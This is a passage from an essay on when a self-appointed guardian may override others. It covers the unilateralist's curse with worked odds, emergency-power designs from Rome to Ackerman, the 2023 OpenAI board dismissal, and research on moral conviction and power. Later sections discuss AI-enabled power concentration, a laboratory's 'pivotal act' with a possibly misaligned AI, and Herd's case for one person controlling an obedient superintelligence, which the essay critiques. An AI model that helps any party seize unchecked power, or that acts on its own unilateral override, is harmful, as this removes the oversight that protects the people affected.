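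In the model, each person's estimate is the true value *V* plus a random error independent of everyone else's. If *V* is negative, each person wrongly judges the step worthwhile with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), where *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is below *x*. The chance that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose several people each have a key that opens a dam's gates, and opening them would do harm that we score as −1. Each person estimates this value independently, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth. Each opens the gates if her estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1. One person makes an error that large 16% of the time. In a group of five, the chance that everyone leaves the gates shut is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so the gates open 58%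 of the time. With ten people, they open 82% of the time, although each person is as careful and unselfish as before.

If everyone else with the same keys and readings has left the gates shut, an engineer who is ready to open them has reason to suspect their own estimate. Adding engineers raises the chance of a mistaken opening less when their errors aren't independent. Ten engineers who learned from the same teacher and rely on the same faulty gauge may all be wrong together. In the extreme case, they would open the gates only as often as one engineer would, 16% of the time, but their agreement would then be no better evidence than one engineer's opinion.

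### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this situation should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to offset the extra actions that the unilateralist's curse would cause. One way to do this is to share data and reasoning before anyone acts. But that may take too long, and they may not know who the others are. Even people with the same facts often still disagree.

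A second remedy is for each person to discount her own estimate. A sensible bidder offers less than she thinks an item is worth, because if she wins, she has probably overrated it. Similarly, someone who could act alone should ask what the step is worth if she is the most optimistic person in the group. In a version of the model where good and bad steps are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each person in a group of two should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and each person in a group of four only if it is above 1. If four key-holders at the dam followed this rule, the chance that any of them opened the gates would fall from 50% to about 9%.

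*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who can act alone can largely escape the unilateralist's curse by adjusting their estimates properly, and that it is a common mistake to think the curse affects all of them. But to make this adjustment they need some idea of how many others could act and how large everyone's errors are, and few people can do the mathematics under pressure.

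The third remedy is to keep your own opinion but let the group decide what to do, or "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the curse, though that person could still make mistakes. It is more practical to follow existing laws and institutions or to hold a majority vote. People who can't communicate could act only if they think a majority would agree. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until the following February, when they agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in California.

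Bostrom and colleagues do not settle who should vote. If only people able to act can vote, enthusiasts may be overrepresented, because people who thought the step was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to take it. The vote may also exclude millions of people whom the step would affect. At the dam, a vote among the key-holders would exclude the farmers and the townspeople.

If the engineer follows existing institutions, she leaves the gates shut, because the council has voted to keep them shut. She might object that everyone's errors are the same size in the model, while she has watched this dam for eleven years. If her errors really are smaller, her estimate should count for more. But the claim that they are smaller is premise 2, and so far only she has vouched for it.

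### Does deference favour inaction?

The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* remarks that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from doing something. If everyone deferred to the group, many useful things might never happen. Bostrom and colleagues take this objection seriously, because much of what we now call progress began with people whose contemporaries would have voted against them. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, though most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't.

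Bostrom and his co-authors reply that we may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did damage. They also suggest that a vote that included the public might have supported Ellsberg. And they point out that the curse works in reverse when any one person can block a step, as each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can. The most pessimistic person then decides, and good steps fail too often. The model gives these results for five people with the same errors as before:

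| Rule | A step worth −1 goes ahead | A step worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person may act | 58% | over 99% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 97% |
| Any one person may veto | under 1% | 42% |

Deferring to a majority therefore prevents most of the harmful steps but very few of the good ones. Waiting until everyone agrees blocks over half of the good ones.

But these figures hold only if the group has no bias against acting. Suppose a step is worth +1 but everyone tends to underrate it by 2, perhaps because taking it would embarrass them. Their estimates then average about −1, so a majority approves the step only 3% of the time, while at least one of the five would take it alone 58% of the time. The curse helps in such a case, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that it may have been beneficial in the past, when scholars were too deferential to authority.

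A guardian who uses this defence needs evidence of the group's bias other than its disagreement with her. Otherwise she is again shielding her own judgment from challenge. Ellsberg is also an awkward precedent for her, because he gave information to the public and let people decide what to do about the war.

### What a feeling of certainty is worth

Suppose guardians propose 1,000 overrides, of which 100 are warranted, meaning that the danger is real and the override would prevent it. Suppose they feel certain in 95% of the 100 warranted cases and 30% of the 900 unwarranted ones. They then feel certain in 95 warranted cases and 270 unwarranted ones, so they are right in 95 of the 365 cases where they feel certain, or 26%.

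A guardian needs to know how often the danger is real when she feels sure. She may instead remember how often she felt sure when the danger was real, which was nearly always. Her certainty is some evidence, since it raises the probability that the danger is real from 10% to 26%, but she is still wrong about three times out of four when she feels sure. Yudkowsky makes the same kind of argument without numbers in *Ethical Injunctions*. If you conclude that you should murder an innocent person who has helped you, he says, it is far more likely that you have made a mistake than that you are right.

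Nobody has counted real overrides in this way, and the result depends heavily on the figures used. If 30% of proposed overrides were warranted, guardians who felt certain would be right 58% of the time. With the original 10%, they would be right more than half the time only if guardians felt certain in fewer than about 11% of the unwarranted cases.

The guardian also has to compare the harm that a warranted override prevents, *B*, with the harm that a mistaken one causes, *M*. If she acts in all 365 cases in which she is certain, she prevents 95*B* of harm and causes 270*M*. She prevents more harm than she causes only if *B* is more than 270/95, or about 2.84, times as large as *M*. More generally, a guardian who is right with probability *p* should act only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*M*. If the two harms are equal, she needs to be more than 50% likely to be right, and her 26% is far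 below that.

### Raising the stakes

The engineer will say that the wall failing would be much more than 2.84 times as bad as opening the gates unnecessarily. She is comparing three thousand lives with forty farms, assuming the farmers leave in time. On these figures she should open the gates even though the wall will probably hold. This is a strength of the argument from catastrophe, since it can be right to act on a small chance of disaster, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

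But the same reasoning also permits overrides when the guardian doesn't feel certain. Since one in ten proposed overrides is warranted, carrying out all of them does less expected harm than carrying out none once the danger is more than 9 times as bad as a mistaken override. Once it is more than 126 times as bad, overriding does less expected harm even in the 635 cases where she doesn't feel certain, although only 5 of those are warranted. At that point her experience and judgment no longer affect the decision, so anyone who can describe a big enough disaster would have the same permission.

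A guardian also estimates the stakes herself. In Mill's time, some people made a similar argument, wanting to protect certain beliefs from criticism on the grounds that society needed them, whether or not they were true. Mill replied in *On Liberty* that this only shifts the assumption of infallibility "from one point to another", because the usefulness of a belief is as open to dispute as its truth. The size of a danger is open to dispute too. If a guardian thinks the danger is 10 times as bad as a mistake but has exaggerated it fourfold, the danger is really only 2.5 times as bad, and she shouldn't act on her certainty.

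The harm of a mistake often grows with the danger as well, because stopping a larger danger usually takes more power. A laboratory that carried out a pivotal act with an AI it wrongly believed to be aligned could cause the extinction it was trying to prevent. The harm it risked causing would then be about equal to the harm it hoped to prevent, so the laboratory would need to be more than 50% likely to be right, however many lives were at stake.

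An independent reviewer could improve those odds. Suppose the reviewer agrees with 80% of the warranted overrides that guardians feel certain about, and with 20% of the unwarranted ones. Agreement then raises the probability that the guardian is right from 26% to 58%, and an objection lowers it to 8%. The engineer's colleague has objected, so on these figures the danger would have to be more than 11 times as bad as a mistake to justify an override.

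She may well think that even an 8% chance of losing the whole town below the dam is worse than flooding forty farms. But the council could accept that argument without trusting her judgment of the wall. If the councillors still vote no, they must think the chance is smaller or weigh the farms and the town differently.

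## The case for limited and answerable protectors

The engineer and the council are arguing over the gates with a storm a day away and no agreed way to decide. They could have made a rule during a dry summer. The council might have named outside engineers who could declare an emergency at the dam, decided who would then control the gates and for how long, and promised an inquiry afterwards. Supporters of this middle position accept that some dangers call for a protector with unusual powers. But they want others to appoint her, limit what she can do and be able to dismiss her, so that much less depends on premise 3, that she is fit to hold the power.

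### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic used an office like this for about three hundred years. Two consuls normally governed together, and each could block the other. The Senate could ask them to name a dictator to deal with a crisis, and he outranked every other magistrate until he had done so. A consul made the appointment but, as Ackerman (2004) explains in *The Emergency Constitution*, could not choose himself. He therefore lost power by naming a dictator and had good reason to resist unless the danger was real.

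The Roman dictator had the power of life and death, but he was appointed for a specific task, depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. In 363 BC the Romans appointed Lucius Manlius dictator to hammer a nail into a temple wall, a ritual against plague. He began raising troops for a war instead. His opponents forced him to resign, and he faced prosecution the following year. Machiavelli, who admired the office, wrote that a dictator could not take authority away from the Senate or the people, or replace the city's institutions with new ones.

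Ackerman says that none of about ninety dictators stayed longer than the six months allowed. According to *Dictator* (2022), a review of the historian Mark Wilson's book on the office, Wilson argues that some did, and that the convention that mattered was to resign once the task was done. He found only one dictator in 66 recorded cases who tried to stay beyond his mandate. If he is right, the narrow task limited dictators more than the six-month limit did.

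The office then fell out of use for about 120 years, until the general Sulla revived it in 82 BC. After winning a civil war, he got an assembly to pass a law making him dictator so that he could write laws and reconstitute the state. No consul had been free to choose someone else. The task had no obvious end, and the law gave him immunity for anything he had done or would do. Sulla did resign once he thought he had finished. Julius Caesar took the office for increasingly long terms: eleven days in 49 BC to run elections, then about a year, then a ten-year term, and early in 44 BC a term with no end date. A group of senators killed him within weeks, and Mark Antony had the office abolished.

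Wilson thinks the early dictators kept to their mandates partly because they stood alone before the whole community and had no army loyal to them personally, though his reviewer finds that debatable. Sulla and Caesar did have such armies, and the old conventions could not restrain commanders whose soldiers would follow them whatever the Senate decided.

### Rossiter's eleven conditions

The political scientist Clinton Rossiter, in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), studied how Germany, France, Britain and the United States had governed themselves in wars and depressions. He concluded that democracies give up emergency powers at their peril, and he set eleven conditions for using them:

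1. The powers must be necessary to preserve the state and its constitution.
2. The people who will hold them must not be the ones who decide to create them.
3. The government must provide for their end at the start.
4. Every use must have a basis in the constitution or the law.
5. The government must not invade any right, or change any procedure, more than the crisis requires.
6. No measure should be permanent.
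7. The emergency government should include every part of the public that wants to defend the constitution.
8. Someone must remain responsible for every action.
9. The people who hold the powers must not decide when they end.
10. The powers must not outlast the crisis.
11. The country must then return as nearly as possible to the way it was.

Rossiter took from Rome his second condition, that those who will use emergency powers should not be the ones who declare the emergency, and saw that modern states often ignore it. He thought the French state of siege came closest in theory, because the legislature declared it and the executive used the powers. But he doubted that the legislature would decide independently where one disciplined party controls both. Most of an American president's emergency powers took effect when the president alone declared an emergency, and Rossiter thought this made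 presidents use them more often. Levinson and Balkin's article, also called *Constitutional Dictatorship*, uses the term for any arrangement that lets someone make and apply binding decisions without timely legal checks, and finds elements of it in the modern presidency.

Rossiter made one large exception. He considered Abraham Lincoln the greatest of constitutional dictators, even though Lincoln had appointed himself. Rossiter says only that Lincoln "had no alternative". When the Civil War began in April 1861, Congress was not sitting, and mobs in Baltimore were interfering with troop trains bound for Washington. But any guardian can claim to have had no alternative, so the exception is much safer if it lasts only until the proper body can meet.

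### Three modern designs

Ackerman would have the law grant emergency powers that expire. He had in mind the aftermath of terrorist attacks, when a frightened public wants the government to act at once. The executive could act alone for a week, or for two at most if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and any later extension 80%. After about half a year, 21 legislators out of 100 could therefore end the emergency by voting against an extension. Ackerman expects presidents to use the powers more gently if they know these votes are coming. He also wants the state to compensate innocent people it has detained.

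A time limit alone would be a much weaker safeguard. Ackerman notes that Israeli law limited a state of emergency to one year but let a simple majority renew it indefinitely, and that Israel had been in a state of emergency since its creation. Rossiter saw a danger in making emergency powers too easy to use. Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take whatever measures he thought necessary to restore public order, and governments came to rely on it. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, opposed a separate set of rules for emergencies and were wary of talk about setting the American constitution aside to save it.

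Under the legal scholar Oren Gross's extra-legal model, officials may break the law if they believe it is the only way to prevent a calamity, provided they openly admit what they have done. The public then decides whether to punish them or ratify the act. The law itself doesn't change, so later officials can't treat the act as a lawful precedent. Officials also have a reason to hesitate, because they can't know how the public will respond.

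Thomas Jefferson acted in much this spirit in 1803, when he bought the Louisiana Territory from France without believing that the constitution authorised it. In his introduction to a later edition of Rossiter's book, William Quirk points out that Americans could have punished Jefferson but could not have given Louisiana back to Napoleon. The model therefore works poorly for acts that nobody can undo. Ackerman also worries that officials who make a virtue of lawlessness will stir up more panic to keep their powers. And the public that judges the act may include everyone who gained from it, as the town would if the engineer flooded the farms.

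Gross's model still fits her best. She could open the gates, call the council before dawn, hand over the keys and her readings, and accept whatever followed. A guardian who hides the act or keeps copies of the keys can't appeal to the model.

A state can also give a job to a permanent body that politicians don't direct from day to day, such as a court or a central bank. In Britain the government sets the inflation target, and a committee of the Bank of England sets the interest rate it thinks will meet that target. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in a public letter. In extreme economic circumstances the Treasury may give the Bank orders about interest rates, but the orders lapse after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve them. Judges' powers are narrower in another way, because judges can't act until someone brings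 a case. They publish their reasons, and a higher court can overrule them.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in *Unelected Power* (2018) when this sort of delegation is compatible with democracy. He argued that a legislature should delegate only when it can state a clear goal and check whether the body is meeting it, when the public's preferences about that goal are fairly settled, and when politicians would have trouble keeping a promise to pursue it themselves, as they do when an election is near and cheap loans are popular. He also argued that the legislature should make the major choices about values and about who gains and who loses itself.

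The council could decide in advance how much risk to the town justifies flooding the farms. It could rule, for instance, that the dam's gates open if the chance of failure passes 5%, and leave independent engineers to judge whether it has. The farmers would get a fairer hearing before a storm than during one, but the council would still need to protect them from the town, which could always outvote them.

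### Schmitt's objection

The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt thought that no rule could control a real emergency. *Dictatorship* (Schmitt, 1926) defines dictatorship as state power used without legal constraints to overcome an abnormal situation, such as war or civil unrest. No law can list every such situation in advance or specify what each will require. Someone has to decide that the ordinary rules no longer apply, and in Schmitt's view that person holds the real power. As he had written in 1922, in a line Ackerman quotes, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." A constitution can limit a dictator to six months, but the text can't stop him from staying longer if he decides the emergency requires it.

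Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and Ackerman calls him a fascist thinker who used the idea to attack liberal democracy. That is a reason to be wary of his politics, but it doesn't show that his argument is wrong.

A better answer is that "the exception" covers several decisions, which different people can make. In Rome the Senate called for a dictator, a consul named him, and the Senate controlled his money. Schmitt could reply that if they came into conflict, everything would depend on whom the soldiers obeyed, and Sulla's career supports him. A legal text can't enforce itself, but a published end date still matters because every soldier and official knows from that day that the man giving orders no longer has the right to. Without one, each of them has to decide alone when the man has gone too far, and guess whether anyone else agrees.

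Scheppele (2023), in *States of Emergency as a Script for Undermining Constitutional Government*, also doubts that real emergencies fit Schmitt's theory. Governments usually change the law in a crisis rather than abandon it, so some legal limits normally remain to be defended. This is only partly reassuring because, as her title indicates, a government can use emergency law itself to undermine a constitution.

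Even those who reject Schmitt's theory may worry that limits fail exactly when people need them. Rossiter conceded that executives usually ask for more power than they need and that courts are powerless to stop them. During the Second World War the American government interned tens of thousands of citizens of Japanese descent. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the military order that had excluded them from the West Coast, and Congress did not grant compensation until 1988. Under Article 48 the German parliament could demand that the president revoke his emergency measures, but he could dissolve parliament.

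The German case gives some support to better constitutional design, since a constitution can forbid a president to dismiss the body that checks him. Quirk doubts that better wording would have been enough, and says it was German democracy that failed. Rossiter's remedy was to keep the legislature sitting. He thought the British Parliament of 1942 had shown that one can criticise a government and still help it fight a war. These examples don't show that limits hold reliably in a panic. But a guardian with no limits will be in the same panic, so weak limits are better than none, unless they stop her from preventing the disaster.

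The main drawback of the middle position is that the protector has to stand aside even when the people who can declare an emergency are wrong to refuse. Ackerman can accept this because he doesn't think terrorism threatens the survival of established democracies, so he thinks ending an emergency too early is bad but not fatal. Someone who believes the danger is human extinction will find this much harder to accept.

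### The OpenAI board

People who control advanced AI may be able to discard such limits. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that people in authority might remove limits on their power once these become inconvenient. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had tried to build a limit into its structure, and its board tested that limit in November 2023.

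OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AGI for the benefit of all humanity. In 2019 it needed far more money, so it created a company that could pay investors a capped return. The nonprofit's board kept control and was supposed to put the mission ahead of profit. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, describes this as a system for restraining the company's leaders. The board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and investors had no vote on it.

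On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors, told him on a video call. The board said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, signed first, although she had herself told the board about problems with Altman's management, and Sutskever signed too. Four days after the dismissal, the board agreed to Altman's return, and most of the directors who had removed him later left the board.

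The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but little other power. The staff were loyal to him, and he had won over Microsoft, whose money the company needed. The Roman Senate held the money a dictator depended on, but OpenAI's directors depended on the man they were supposed to control. His supporters could defeat the board without breaking any rule, because employees may resign and another company may hire them. The directors could have refused to give in, but they might have been left with a company that had almost no employees. So people with no right to overrule a lawful guardian can still override it in practice.

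The employees were not necessarily wrong. Many had money at stake in a planned share sale, but they also had almost no information to judge by. Four directors, who answered to no voters or shareholders, had made a drastic decision and given one vague sentence as the reason. Employees could not tell from that sentence whether the directors were protecting the mission or making a terrible mistake.

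Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. OpenAI's new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, and the company published a summary in March 2024. The review found that the old board had acted within its discretion after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that worries about product safety had not prompted the board's decision.

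In 2026 Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman produced sworn testimony from Murati. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). By then she ran a rival AI company, and the statement she described was made to her, not to the directors. Her testimony still makes the directors' complaint about candour easier to believe, and it adds the kind of detail their announcement lacked.

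The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit form, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman. The employees had to take sides more than two years before they could hear Murati's testimony.

### A checklist for protectors

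These designs suggest six things to look for before giving anyone emergency powers. At the dam, the council could turn them into a rule like this:

- Outside trigger: two of three engineers from other valleys must declare the emergency, and none of them may then run the gates.
- Narrow scope: whoever runs the gates may lower the reservoir to a stated level, and may do nothing else.
- Time limit: the keys go back after three days, and each extension needs a larger majority of the council than the last.
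- Disclosure: the engineers publish their readings and reasons before the gates open, or within hours if there is no time.
- Later review: a judge from outside the valley holds an inquiry, and the town pays the farmers for their losses whatever the judge finds.
- Removal: the council can dismiss the person at the gates at any moment, and keeps someone else on call who knows how to work them.

The engineer could ask for a declaration of emergency under this rule, but if two of the outsiders agreed with her colleague about the seepage, she would have to leave the gates shut.

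## Whether conviction and power worsen judgment

The engineer might accept such a rule for other people and still think it unnecessary for herself, because she means well now and expects to go on meaning well once she controls the gates. Psychologists have tested parts of that expectation by measuring how people rate their own morality, how moral certainty affects their respect for fair procedure, and how they behave when an experimenter puts them in charge. The studies vary widely in quality, and few looked at real guardians.

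### Nearly everyone feels more moral than average

*The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (Tappin and McKay, 2016) analysed ratings from 270 people recruited online. Each person rated themselves and the average person from 1 to 7 on thirty traits, ten each for morality, ability and sociability. On average, people gave themselves 5.9 for honesty and the average person 4.4. For trustworthiness, the scores were 6.1 and 4.3.

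A gap like this can be reasonable. I know much more about myself than about strangers, so a careful guess about strangers will stay nearer the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay asked how much of the gap this caution could justify. If I describe myself much as most people describe themselves, I have good reason to think the average person is like me, so only a small gap is justified. A larger gap is reasonable if my self-description is unusual, because it is then a weaker guide to what others are like.

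They measured how strongly a trait's desirability predicted each set of ratings. For moral traits, each extra point of desirability raised people's ratings of themselves by 0.76 and their ratings of the average person by only 0.21. People's moral self-ratings were very typical of the group, with an average similarity score of 0.85. Dividing 0.21 by 0.85 gives about 0.25, which is how strongly desirability should have predicted the self-ratings, given how people rated others. Caution can't explain the rise from 0.25 to 0.76. For sociability, where people describe themselves in more varied ways, the same calculation gives 0.57. The actual figure was 0.56, so caution explained the whole gap. By this standard, 90% of participants overrated their own morality, 81% their ability and 50% their sociability.

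Tappin and McKay did not measure how honest the participants really were. They judged participants' ratings of strangers against what other people said about themselves, so an exceptionally moral person who rated strangers below herself would also have counted as irrational. They add that underrating strangers may be prudent if trusting a cheat does more harm than doubting an honest person. They used a single online sample, but people's general tendency to rate themselves above average is well established, and Ziano, Mok and Feldman found it again in a 2021 preregistered replication of an older study.

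It's less clear whether feeling superior makes people behave worse. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* (2019) reviews mixed results. In some studies the feeling had no effect on conduct, and in another, people who had just criticised someone else then behaved better. So feeling superior doesn't show that the engineer is untrustworthy, but it is very weak evidence that she is more trustworthy than the councillors, because nearly all of them would feel superior to her too.

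### When the right result excuses the method

The psychologist Linda Skitka uses the term *moral mandate* for a position that someone holds as a matter of basic right and wrong. In *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, Skitka and Houston (2001) first asked 61 students about trials. Most of them strongly agreed that justice requires convicting the guilty and letting the innocent go free. Skitka and Houston then gave 136 other students a newspaper story about a double murder. In some versions, the detective lied to a magistrate to get a search warrant, and in others he was honest. Each version also revealed that the defendant was guilty, revealed that he was innocent, or left the question open.

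When students knew the truth, they judged the outcome largely by whether the verdict matched it. The match explained 41% of the variation in how fair they thought the outcome was. The detective's lie made no detectable difference to that judgment, though students noticed the lie and rated the procedure as less fair because of it. They also thought worse of the procedure when it had produced the wrong verdict.

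A second experiment, with 123 students, used a much worse breach. In half the stories the defendant was executed after a fair trial, and in the other half a victim's father shot him on the way into court. Students who knew he was guilty saw no significant difference in fairness between the two deaths. Only those unsure of his guilt thought the trial made the outcome fairer.

These experiments were small, with roughly twenty students for each version of the second story, and could easily have missed a modest effect of procedure. In the first experiment, even the effect of the detective's lie on students who were unsure of the defendant's guilt fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. No preregistered replication of either experiment is well known. The students also knew from the story who had committed the murder, an advantage no guardian has, so it was not obviously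 irrational for them to think that the murderer got what he deserved. The engineer has only her own belief about the wall, and procedures such as the council's second opinion exist to test such beliefs.

Evidence from real disputes supports this. Skitka (2021) reviews research on moral conviction, including a study of public reactions to a US Supreme Court ruling on physician-assisted suicide. How strongly people felt about the issue as a moral question was a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling than their earlier opinion of the court. Other researchers found a similar pattern when the court ruled on same-sex marriage. In an experiment on abortion, people with strong moral views did not find the way a group divided a donation any fairer when they had a say in it, because they cared only whether the charity was on their side.

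Some effects extended from opinions to behavior. In Mullen and Nadler's *Moral spillovers*, participants read about a legal decision and borrowed a pen to fill in a questionnaire. They were more likely to keep the pen if the decision had violated their moral convictions.

*Does Moral Conviction Really Override Concerns About Procedural Justice* (Napier and Tyler, 2008) challenged the claim that moral conviction overrides concerns about fair procedure. Skitka and Mullen (2008) replied in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* that when people had strong convictions, their opinion of a procedure before the decision had little or no effect on whether they accepted the decision. But they conceded that this earlier opinion sometimes predicted how fair people thought the procedure was afterwards, so the "often" in their title is reasonable.

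The effect has an important limit. Skitka (2002) found that having a moral mandate on abortion, civil rights or immigration was unrelated to how fair people thought political institutions were, as long as those institutions didn't threaten the mandate. So people with strong convictions aren't generally hostile to oversight. They may sincerely respect it for years, then stop when it is about to block something they think morally necessary. A guardian's record of accepting small defeats would then be little help in predicting whether she'd accept a large one.

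People may not notice this change in themselves, because they can find fault with the procedure instead. Researchers at the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business found that a fair process didn't seem fairer to people when its outcome violated their identity. These participants tended to doubt that the decision-maker had considered their views. The engineer could likewise lose a vote and sincerely believe that nobody had listened to her.

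### Noble cause corruption

Most of these participants were judging what somebody else had done. Police officers are closer to guardians, since they hold power over others and many joined to protect people. Criminologists use the term *noble cause corruption* when officers break rules to convict people they believe are guilty, which they distinguish from taking bribes. The criminologist Carl Klockars described the temptation to do this in *The Dirty Harry Problem* (1980), named after the film detective who tortures a kidnapper to find a girl.

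In 1994 the Mollen Commission, which investigated corruption in the New York police, reported that false testimony about arrests and searches was common enough in some precincts for officers to have a word for it, "testilying". Many of them saw nothing wrong with it, because they thought the suspects were guilty. This is what we would expect from the moral mandate experiments, but the commission relied on testimony and case files, which can't show how often officers lie in this way. Officers who lie for overtime pay or promotion also have a reason to describe their motives as noble.

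Even a sincere officer may have the wrong man. In 1975 an English court convicted six men of the Birmingham pub bombings, which had killed 21 people. The Court of Appeal freed them in 1991, after new scientific evidence undermined the forensic case and the police record of their interviews. An officer who tampers with evidence to strengthen the case against a suspect he believes is guilty makes a conviction more likely whether or not the suspect did it, and damages the trial process that could have shown him his mistake.

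### Putting people in charge

An experiment suggests that power can worsen people's judgment of those under them, so it may not limit the harm done by conviction. In David Kipnis's *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), students managed workers in a simulated business. Some managers could raise or cut pay, transfer workers and dismiss them, while others could rely only on persuasion and their position. The workers didn't exist, and every manager saw the same satisfactory output. But the managers with more power gave more orders, rated the work lower and wanted less social contact with the workers. They also tended to credit their own control, rather than the workers' wish to do well, for the workers' effort.

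The study was small, and the students held power for less than an afternoon. But Kipnis assigned the power himself, so a desire for power can't explain the difference between the two groups.

Bendahan and colleagues ran a larger test with real money in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015). Leaders decided how to divide payments between themselves and their followers, and could take more for themselves by reducing the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders were more likely to do this if they had more followers or more options. In the second, with 240, people who had scored as more honest beforehand behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. This suggests that choosing an honest guardian is not a reliable safeguard against the misuse of power.

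Power also seems to affect how people use advice. See and colleagues (2011) combined co-workers' ratings with experiments and found that people with more power took less advice, mainly because they were more confident, and that this made their judgments less accurate. Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) is another well-known paper on the same question, but Harvard found that Francesca Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Diederik Stapel, who co-wrote *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (2010), admitted to inventing data elsewhere. Neither paper should count as evidence until independent researchers have repeated the work.

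In much of this research, participants only write about a time when they had power over somebody, and the experimenters assume that remembering power has similar effects to having it. The Many Labs 3 project (2016) repeated an influential study of this kind at many universities and did not replicate its finding that power makes people worse at taking another person's perspective. Experiments in which people control real payments deserve more trust.

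Some researchers think that power mostly frees people to act on what they already care about. DeCelles and colleagues (2012) studied working adults and students, and measured how important it was to them to be a moral person. Power went with more selfish behaviour among people who cared little about this, and with less among those who cared a lot. This is hard to reconcile with Bendahan and colleagues' result on honesty, though the two teams measured different traits and only one followed people over repeated decisions. If power does amplify character, it might make a good guardian better, but people would still need a way to identify good guardians.

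People may also be poor judges of whether they deserve power. Kandul and Nikolaychuk (2023), in *I win it's fair, you win it's not*, ran a game in which one player got to divide the money. The choice seemed to depend on what the participants had done but was random. Whether people considered the procedure legitimate depended partly on whether it had favoured them.

### Change, selection and silence

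Powerful people may behave badly because power has changed them, because ruthless people are better at getting power, or because nobody dares tell the powerful the truth. These explanations are easy to confuse because all three predict that rulers will behave worse than their subjects.

Experiments that assign power can isolate how power changes people. Kipnis's managers hadn't competed for the job, and the effect appeared anyway, so selection can't fully explain it. But these experiments don't measure how much worse the effect is when people compete for power, as they nearly always do in politics and business.

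A ruler can lose honest feedback without being bad or being changed by power. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and did it by slaughtering so many animals that he crippled production in later years. A kinder leader could have received the same false report. Kipnis's results with managers suggest a subtler version of the problem. Someone who can punish people for disobeying can't easily tell whether they agree with her, and may stop wondering whether they do.

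Each explanation calls for a different safeguard. A short term of office limits how far power can change someone, but it does little about selection if the next person had to be just as ruthless to win. Letting outsiders appoint the guardian helps with selection. Protecting critics and publishing the readings helps with feedback. The engineer is a fairly mild case, since she took a job looking after a dam and didn't set out to control a valley. Selection still affects her through the unilateralist's curse, because an engineer who opens the gates against a vote will usually be among the most confident engineers.

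### Could secure power make people better?

Seth Herd accepts much of this history but draws the opposite conclusion. In the summer of 2026 he published *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* on a forum about AI and rationality. Herd imagines an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that obeys a single person, who therefore has no rivals, and asks what that person would do over decades or centuries.

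He argues that rulers have behaved badly mostly because they were insecure, greedy for scarce resources or misinformed. Many monarchs knew that losing the throne might mean torture and death for themselves and their families. Russian nobles exploited their serfs most harshly when they faced financial ruin. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have nobody to fear and would not need anyone's labour. He could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself, and he could learn the truth by asking the superintelligence.

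Herd thinks that most people have more goodwill than ill will towards others, and that safety brings out the goodwill. He expects that an ordinarily decent ruler would improve with endless time to reflect, hear criticism and consult an honest adviser. As he puts it, "secure power probably purifies". On this view, the guardian wouldn't need to be fully fit for power when she takes it, because holding it securely would make her fit.

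He estimates a 90 to 99% chance of good or very good results and a 1 to 10% chance of truly horrible ones, though he stresses that he is very unsure. The horrible outcomes are possible mainly because a sadist or someone without empathy might end up in control. He would prefer that nobody build such a system yet, and he thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person. He defends concentrated power because he thinks the likely alternative, in which many people control AI that can invent new weapons, is worse.

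Herd is right that no ruler has ever been in this position, so history can't refute him directly. But the experiments bear on some steps of his argument. Kipnis's managers had no rivals and faced no danger, yet they came to look down on their workers. The leaders studied by Bendahan and colleagues couldn't lose their positions to their followers either, and honest people among them still got worse. Security alone evidently didn't prevent either change. Herd could fairly reply that those leaders gained money by cheating, whereas his ruler would already have everything. No experiment can create such abundance to test this.

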